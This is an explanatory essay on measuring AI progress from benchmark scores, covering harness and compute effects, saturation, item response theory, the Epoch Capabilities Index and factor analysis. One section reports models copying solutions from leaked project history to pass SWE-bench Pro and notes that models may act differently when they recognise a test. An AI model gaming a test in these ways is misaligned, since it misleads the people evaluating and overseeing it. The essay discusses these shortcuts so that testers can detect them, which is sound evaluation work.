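To find out whether a model has improved, a tester should run the old and new models under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July on a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish, using ARC Prize's own harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same games and harness, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. The difference between 7.8% and 99.9% is 92 points, but 37 of those depend on the harness. The other 55 are good evidence of a better model, although a shared harness puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on memory that the harness removes.

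Extra computing during the test, spent on longer reasoning or repeated attempts, can raise the same model's score by a lot. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The real benefit is smaller because a model often repeats its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. That is about five points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* adds that the version of o3 released to the public did not offer the level of computing that earned the higher score.

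Whether a gain from extra computing counts as progress depends on the claim. If the claim is about what AI systems can accomplish, the gain counts as long as somebody would pay for the computing and the system can pick out its best attempt without seeing the answers. A programmer can run ten candidate patches through a test suite, but there is no comparable way to check ten business plans. If the claim is that the model itself improved, the old and new models need to be tested with equal computing budgets, preferably at several levels. The new model may keep improving with larger budgets after the old one stops, and a test at a single small budget would miss that.

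Budgets are hard to equalize because a run with more reasoning can cost less. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run was the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000, while the run without reasoning cost almost $50,000, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. With OpenAI's memory features, the score was above 96% at every level of effort, so the benefit of extra reasoning depended heavily on the harness.

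### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

A model may also pass by copying the answer during the test. In benchmarks that use real software projects, the files sometimes include the project's later history, which contains the correct fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from this history.

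Weak tests can also raise a score without a real improvement, because an incomplete fix can pass them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the automated review put the figure at 4.1%. If those counts are right, weak tests could add between four and nine percentage points to a score. The relative effect can be much larger when scores are low. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites a 2024 reanalysis of SWE-bench in which one agent's success rate dropped from about 12.5% to about 4% once the researchers excluded leaked solutions and passes due to weak tests.

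Testers can detect these shortcuts by reading the records of successful runs, rerunning the test without the project history, or adding tests that the original lacked. A stricter standard is whether the project's maintainers would accept the patch. Shortcuts are a particular problem for measuring gains because a more capable model may also be better at finding them. The bias would then grow from one model to the next instead of canceling out. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

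### New versions of a benchmark

Another check is to change the test and see whether the result holds. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul argues that a reliable test is enough to support a ranking, but a claim about capability needs results that hold beyond the benchmark. On this view, rewording the questions should leave the ranking of models unchanged, but changing the structure of the tasks should make scores fall sharply.

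Paul tested the first prediction on 264,761 paraphrased questions and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the model rankings agreed. Tau is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch, and it stayed above 0.9. With ten models, which form 45 pairs, a tau that high would mean at most two pairs switched. High scores still hid differences between models. Of two models with perfect scores, one was about 40 times as sensitive to rewording as the other.

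For the second prediction, Paul compares benchmarks with their successors. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. They also fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, but there the models' ranking stayed the same.

The 16-point drop in coding scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and about 30% of them are broken, so some decline would be likely even if the earlier score were genuine. The earlier score is also doubtful, because a model that scores 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified must have passed at least 51 of the roughly 82 items that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. The two scores alone are therefore not enough to separate the effects of harder tasks, faulty tests and contamination.

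ARC-AGI-3 is also a very different test from ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since 2019, from static puzzles to interactive games that require exploration, planning and memory. ARC-AGI-2 counts correct answers, while ARC-AGI-3 deducts points for wasted moves, so a score of 0.37% does not mean that a model could handle only 0.37% of the games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since recovered. The highest score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The May figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

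| Month (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC-AGI-3 scoring became more lenient in April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline changed from the second-best human player to more typical human play. The best models still scored below half a percent in May, so the change explains little of the later rise in scores.

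Even after the recovery, Paul's narrower point holds that, in March, a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 did not justify the claim that a model could learn an unfamiliar game. But the recovery makes the collapse weaker evidence of a lasting limit on what these models can do, because the limit mostly disappeared within six months, and the results with other harnesses suggest that part of it was never a limit of the models themselves.

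It is less clear whether the earlier gains on ARC-AGI-2 contributed to the recovery. Developers had months after the launch to train models on similar games. Keeping the test games private guards against leaked solutions, but not against practice with the format. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and it will require models to come up with new ideas. Strong scores from the start would be evidence that models' gains carry over to new kinds of task. If scores collapse again and then recover quickly, that would suggest models need practice with each new format.

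## Judging the size of a gain

If the gain on the software-repair benchmark, from 60% to 75%, passes all these checks, the new model really is better, but we still have to judge by how much.

### Order and distance

The mix of items on a test determines how progress shows up in the score. If a test has 10 easy items, 80 medium ones that all depend on the same skill, and 10 very hard ones, a model that acquires the skill jumps from 10% to 90%. Solving the last ten items adds only ten points, even if that takes years of further research. Lizka gives the example of FrontierMath, where a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. A new training method may have improved the model's mathematics in general, or the model may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems required. Somebody has to look at the problems to find out which explanation is right.

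An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts anywhere on the scale, so warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same change as warming from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

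Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, grants that a benchmark score is a ratio scale for correct answers, since a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. As a measure of the underlying ability, it may be no better than ordinal, showing only which model is more able. Nobody would say that a student who gets six of ten questions right is 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. An ordinal scale is enough to rank two models, but calling a new model a big leap or saying that progress is slowing requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability.

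### Floors, ceilings and saturation

Scores are least informative near the bottom and top of a test's range. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. A better model could have gained only about 8 points on GSM8K, while OTIS Mock AIME could barely distinguish GPT-4 from weaker models.

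In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which a new generation of models may end. They leave human-level performance out of the definition because models can match people and still differ measurably from one another.

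To put a number on saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = exp(−R²)

The saturation index S compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with SE, the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation. At 0.7, the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors.

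The figure of nearly half depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. To keep huge test sets from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. For example, if a benchmark has 900 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%, counting the items as 30 gives a standard error of 6.8 points and an S of 0.58, or moderate saturation. With all 900 items, the standard error is 1.2 points, the gap between the models is four times that, and S is practically zero. When they recalculated the index using every item, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the share they count as saturated. The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. It uses the best score so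 far as the ceiling, so a test on which the top five models all score 20% can count as highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in benchmarks that experts had curated and in those with larger test sets. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower S for the same scores. Keeping the test items private made little difference, although only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues call age a strong predictor in their introduction, but their direct comparison provides weaker evidence. In that comparison, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. If the index is roughly right, many benchmarks stop being useful for comparing the best models within two years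 of release. After that, we would expect gains to shrink even if AI progress did not slow.

### Converting scores into ability

Item response theory, one of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson compared, offers a way to correct for floors and ceilings. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here P(correct) is the probability that a model solves an item, C is the model's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The slope *a* sets how sharply this probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

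With a = 1, raising C − D from −4 to −3 increases the chance of success from 1.8% to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the chance from 37.8% to 62.2%, a gain of 24.5 points. Ability rises by one unit in both cases, but the second gain in the chance of success is more than eight times as large.

We can also use the formula to convert a gain in score into a gain in ability. If we treat the whole software-repair benchmark as one item with a slope of 1, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7. The gain from 60% to 75% doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, which takes 0.69 units. Another 0.69 units would double the odds again, to 6, and bring the score to 86%. By this measure, the second gain of eleven points would be as large an improvement as the first gain of fifteen.

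The scoring rule can also distort the size of a gain. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, including some kinds of arithmetic, that smaller language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the metric. Suppose an answer takes ten independent steps and counts only if all ten are right. When a model's reliability on each step rises from 50% to 70%, its score rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. When reliability rises from 70% to 90%, the score rises from 2.8% to 35%. A metric that gave credit for each correct step would show a gain of 20 points both times. This was a good reason to doubt that the underlying skill had appeared all at once. The jump can still matter, because someone who needs the complete answer may have no use for nine correct steps out of ten.

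### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues covered a wider range by linking benchmarks through models that had taken several of them. Suppose that models A and B take test 1 and score 27% and 73%. If the slope is 1 for every test, A's ability is one unit below the test's difficulty and B's is one unit above, so B is two units ahead of A. Models B and C then take test 2 and also score 27% and 73%. C is therefore two units ahead of B, and test 2 is two units harder than test 1. This puts C four units ahead of A, although the two never took the same test.

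Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They applied the formula to each benchmark as a whole, so D became the benchmark's overall difficulty and *a* reflected how widely the difficulty of its tasks varied. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. The program used no information about release dates or computing power.

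Many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model had done well on them yet.

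### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on 41 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Overview*). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The same rise in ECI can produce very different score gains on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same estimated difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 145, its expected score goes up by 10 points on WeirdML and by 23 on ARC-AGI. The gain also depends on where on the index the rise starts. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI put Gemini 1.0 Pro at 117 and the first GPT-4 at 126, yet both scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130,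 and o3-mini, at 139, were about as far apart, but they scored 7% and 64% on that benchmark.

In 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. The original method found one best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new one is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values with a probability attached to each. For each model, Epoch AI now reports the average of that range and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Because the method estimates all the models together, it can give the probability that one is more capable than another.

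The revision also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others. A model originally qualified if it had scores on at least four benchmarks, but it now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks separate models best.

The curve never reaches 100%, so no finite capability would predict a perfect score. Epoch AI therefore records 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 99.9%, taken alone, would put a model 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% would put it 9.2 units above. The choice of cut-off can therefore change a model's estimated capability, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The effect is probably largest for the newest models, which get the most near-perfect scores.

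Small differences in ECI mean little. In one of Epoch AI's tables, o3 has an ECI of 147.1 and o3-pro has 147.5, but the 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3. Epoch AI also warns that a single ECI value is meaningless without a comparison, and that a highly specialized model can excel in its field despite a low ECI. It adds that developers who optimize for particular benchmarks can make their models look more capable than they are. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do.

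Epoch AI claims that the index's scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If that is right, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is a somewhat larger advance than the 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

### Whether capability has units

Lewis rejects this claim. The formula treats the step from 27% to 50% as equal to the step from 88% to 95% because of the logistic curve's shape, and nobody has shown that the two steps take equal amounts of capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Lewis reports that it fit the data about as well as the logistic curve, with each explaining around 87% of the variation in scores. But going from 89% to 99% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 60% on the straight line, and six times as large on the logistic curve.

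For broad trends, the choice of curve matters less. Lewis found that the models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, and expects most reasonable curves to give a similar overall picture. Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that distinguish the current best models, so they keep replacing old benchmarks with new ones. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to ever smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The statistical model can separate these two changes only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once we shift and stretch it.

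This could affect one of the index's main findings. ECI growth appears to have sped up in mid-2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers also released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 on, and Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from testing models on what they had just become good at. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the index had handled the steeper benchmarks correctly. Fitting the index separately to older and newer benchmarks would be a useful test, but Lewis did not run it, and each fit would have very little data.

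Users' impressions do not settle how large a gain is either. Ho and colleagues estimated that models may have improved twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the earlier jump had impressed many people more. They suggest that there were too few scores for older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable. Lewis thinks equal steps on the index are not equally impressive. Impressions are a poor standard for judging a scale, but they are relevant here because Epoch AI describes equal steps as equally impressive.

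Units also determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. Charts of the ECI show a fairly straight line, while charts of time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, curve sharply upwards. Ho and colleagues found that one predicts the other well:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

If C rises by 0.55 units every year, the time horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year. A straight line for C and an exponential curve for the time horizon can therefore describe the same models improving at the same pace, so choosing one chart over the other does not settle whether AI is advancing steadily or taking off.

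Lewis argues that measuring capability in minutes of time horizon leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute counted equally, the 426-minute gain between them would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This is a strong reason not to treat minutes as equal steps of ability, but it does not prove that the logarithm is the right scale. Lewis allows that human intuition might compress real differences, as our eyes compress differences in brightness.

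We can sometimes tell which of two gaps in capability is larger without having an exact unit. Lewis compares capability to democracy, which also lacks a natural unit. Most people would still agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. We can reasonably say that GPT-5 is much further in capability from GPT-2 than from o3, but we cannot say how many times further.

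### Human time, money and computing power as units

One reply is to measure something that already has units. Lizka accepts time horizons and AI agents' profits as natural measures because they estimate real quantities. An hour is always sixty minutes, and two one-hour tasks contain as much work as one two-hour task.

But the length of a task depends on who does it. METR, the organization that developed time horizons, found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers at tasks that came up in maintaining METR's code. If outsiders took ten times as long on every task, timing METR's engineers instead would divide all the time horizons by ten and leave the growth rate unchanged. A claim that time horizons double every few months can therefore hold whichever group is timed, but anyone claiming that a model can do "eight-hour tasks" would need to specify who takes eight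 hours to do them.

The time people need for a task is also a better measure of labor than of ability. Lewis notes that this time grows roughly exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A student might take weeks to solve an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour, even though the doctoral student is not hundreds of times better at mathematics. Even as a measure of labor, task length tracks productivity only loosely. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers first found a 20% slowdown with AI and later, with many caveats, a 20% speed-up.

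Lewis considers money the least bad unit, because many people ultimately want to know about economic effects. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, but it is a poor guide to how much the model itself improved, because it also depends on competing products and how well people have learned to use the model. A slightly better model could win most of a market, just as small differences in skill between footballers lead to enormous differences in earnings. Economic effects also lag behind capability, which limits their use as an early warning.

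Computing power has a true zero too. If a new training method needs only a tenth of the computing power to match an older model, it is ten times as efficient at reaching that level. But as Lewis points out, the new method would not necessarily produce a model ten times as capable if it used the old computing budget.

Each of these units works for claims about the quantity it measures, but converting it into a measure of general capability causes problems. As worded in April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. On the trend that Ho and colleagues describe, progress is constant when measured in capability units, so its rate never doubles, but when progress is measured in minutes of time horizon, its rate doubles about every four months. A threshold like this has no definite meaning until the developer chooses a scale.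 The proposal to halt development once the time horizon passes two months avoids this problem because it only requires judging whether a model has passed a fixed mark.

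## Separating general progress from progress on one kind of task

Even after establishing that the gain on the software-repair benchmark is real, and roughly how large it is, we still need to know how far it extends to other kinds of tasks. A broad improvement would matter far more than a narrow one for a forecast about AI research, which takes many skills that the benchmark doesn't test. Researchers study this by measuring how scores on different benchmarks correlate across many models, and by varying what a model trains on to see which scores change.

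### Factor analysis on a small table

Factor analysis explains many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Here are percentage scores for five invented models on four invented benchmarks:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Contract law | Essays |
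|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 | 35 | 33 |
| B | 46 | 50 | 28 | 36 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 56 | 44 |
| D | 50 | 54 | 64 | 72 |
| E | 78 | 70 | 67 | 65 |

Scores broadly rise from model A to model E, but B is much better than A at mathematics and worse at law, and D writes better essays than E. Algebra and geometry scores correlate at 0.91, and law and essay scores at 0.89. Each mathematical benchmark correlates with each verbal one at 0.69.

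The simplest version of the method assumes a single general factor:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here *z* is model *i*'s score on benchmark *j*, measured in standard deviations from that benchmark's average, and *g* is the model's level on the general factor. The loading, λ (lambda), measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and *u* is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

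One factor cannot reproduce the whole table. To explain the correlations of 0.91 between the two mathematical benchmarks and 0.89 between the two verbal ones, the loadings would have to be about 0.95 for the mathematical benchmarks and 0.94 for the verbal ones. Each mathematical benchmark would then correlate with each verbal one at about 0.90, but the real figure is 0.69. Two factors can reproduce the table if we assume a mathematical ability and a verbal ability that correlate at about 0.77.

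Keeping the second factor is a matter of judgment. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variation. With four benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to four. In this table they are 3.27, 0.52, 0.11 and 0.09, so the first factor alone accounts for 82% of the variation. Kaiser's rule, a popular criterion, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is above 1. By that rule we would keep one factor and ignore the difference between mathematical and verbal ability, although we can see it in the scores.

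Even when a general factor is dominant, a gain can be limited to one kind of task. Suppose a sixth model matches E on law and essays but scores 90% on both mathematical benchmarks. Its estimated general ability will be higher than E's, because the estimate is a weighted sum of all four scores. Any index that combines many benchmarks, including the ECI, can rise in the same way.

### How many factors studies find

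Real benchmarks correlate about as strongly as these invented ones. *One Capability or Many?* summarizes several earlier studies, including one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) that examined 591 models on twelve tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), a rough measure of its size.

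In a thesis posted in February 2026, Ryan Kearns asked how much of the general factor is just scale. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, a single factor explained 72% of the benchmarks' shared variation and correlated with model size. Kearns then fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts scores from scale, and subtracted its predictions from the actual scores. This reduced the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

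With a correlation of 0.64, a model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark should be about 0.64 standard deviations above average on another, with a typical error of 0.77. With the scale-adjusted correlation of 0.48, a model that does one standard deviation better than its scale predicts on one benchmark should do 0.48 standard deviations better than predicted on another, with a typical error of 0.88. Without the first benchmark's result, the typical error would be 1. So when two models are equally large, a lead on one benchmark is weak evidence of a lead on the next.

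Other researchers have found more factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models' results on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding which factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a target for the share of variation the factors should jointly explain. The average eigenvalue is always exactly 1, so even a table of unrelated random numbers produces some eigenvalues above 1, and a table with 44 columns can produce many. A stricter method, Horn's parallel analysis, generates random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would normally produce.

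The factors a study can find also depend on which benchmarks it includes. The invented table can show a verbal factor only because two of its benchmarks are verbal. If we removed the essays, anything that law doesn't share with the remaining benchmarks would count as specific to law. A study with 44 varied benchmarks can therefore find factors that a study with twelve would miss.

The studies conflict less than their factor counts suggest. Factors can correlate with one another, as the mathematical and verbal abilities do above, so a study that reports eight factors and another that reports a strong general factor may be describing similar data. We also can't tell from the number of factors whether a particular gain was general. For that we need to know which benchmark scores rose, and whether they rose more than they usually do for models of the same size or age.

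### One leaderboard in detail

*One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford, applies these methods to recent commercial models. Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work, measure anything that ordinary benchmarks do not. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model with the same program, which removes one common source of bias.

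The dataset covers 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and two tests of customer-service agents. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

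Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, while random tables of the same size rarely produced one above 1.79. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold set by random tables. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule therefore both kept one factor.

To look for finer structure, Zhu also extracted three factors, more than any of the rules supported. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

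That drop of 14.9 percentage points just missed the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set, and he reported the hypothesis as not met. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Much of what looks like general ability on a leaderboard may therefore be the difference between older and newer models. That difference is real, since newer models are better. But when we compare a new model with one from a year earlier, we should expect almost every score to rise, so we learn little from several rising together about what caused any one of them to rise. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem.

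The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but that factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the others, and the individual loadings were very uncertain.

In his second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the typical error by about 9%, from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The improvement was small, but its interval excluded zero. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the result for the fourth was uncertain. Predictions for the eight other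 benchmarks improved slightly more on average, so what the single average misses is not specific to economic work.

These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. When Zhu used random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the single average predicted better than the three factors. The tree methods made larger errors overall, which is a reason to trust the linear result more. But because the three factors' advantage depends on the method, it is weak evidence for how many abilities models have. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have been a better test of whether academic benchmarks can substitute for economic ones.

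The two tests disagree because one is stricter. The economic benchmarks would count as a separate factor only if they shared enough extra variation to stand out from chance in a sample of 96, but a small amount of extra information is enough to improve a prediction. In practice, a single index captures most of the differences between models, and the separate scores add a little. An index is also more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. When Zhu removed six possibly contaminated benchmarks from a similar index in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the models' order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but an estimate that relied on the distances between them changed sharply.

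### Why correlation does not establish transfer

The correlations behind the general factor cannot show whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others, an effect researchers call transfer. Suppose that mathematical training improves only mathematics and legal training improves only law. A developer increases both every year, and the scores of successive models rise from 20% to 40% to 60% in mathematics and from 25% to 45% to 65% in law. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though there is no transfer. In the fourth year the developer increases only the mathematical training. The mathematics score rises to 90%, and a forecaster who relied on the correlation would expect 95% in law, but the law score stays at 65%.

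More computing power, more varied data and a larger staff to work on every weakness can raise many scores at once without any transfer between tasks. Adjusting for model size or release date removes only some of these influences, because two models of the same size and age may still come from companies with very different resources. Desai and colleagues found that a shared test format can also make scores rise together.

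Adjusting for release date can also hide real transfer. If training on mathematics made newer models better at law, law scores would rise with release date, and removing the date trend would remove that improvement too. A low correlation doesn't rule out transfer either. If every developer already trains its models on the same large amount of mathematics, the effect on law cannot show up as a difference between models.

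An experiment can separate general progress from progress on one kind of task. The researcher trains two copies of the same model, with only one part of the training different between them, and tests both on other kinds of task.

### Changing what a model trains on

Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment by training small language models on text alone and on mixtures of text and code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 60% to about 65%. Training on code therefore improved performance on some other tasks, but far less than it improved coding.

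Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, further on mathematics alone by two methods. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems, also improved in other fields. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often led to a loss of general abilities. Two models could therefore make the same gain on a mathematics benchmark but differ in how far that gain extends to other fields, depending on how they were trained.

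The move to reasoning models in 2024 offers a larger but less controlled test, because developers began to use much more reinforcement learning at about that time. This training works best on tasks whose results a program can check, and mathematics and programming have many such tasks. If the new training mainly improved the skills it targeted, progress should have sped up more in those two fields than elsewhere.

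Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, the researchers tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

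Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these three best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, while other models gain 6. Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure, did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted it best.

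Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. This fits the idea that the gains were partly specific to what developers trained on. However, none of the four measures consists of hard-to-check tasks, so the study could not compare the two kinds directly. Heavier reinforcement learning also came into use at the same time as longer reasoning and larger computing budgets during tests, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

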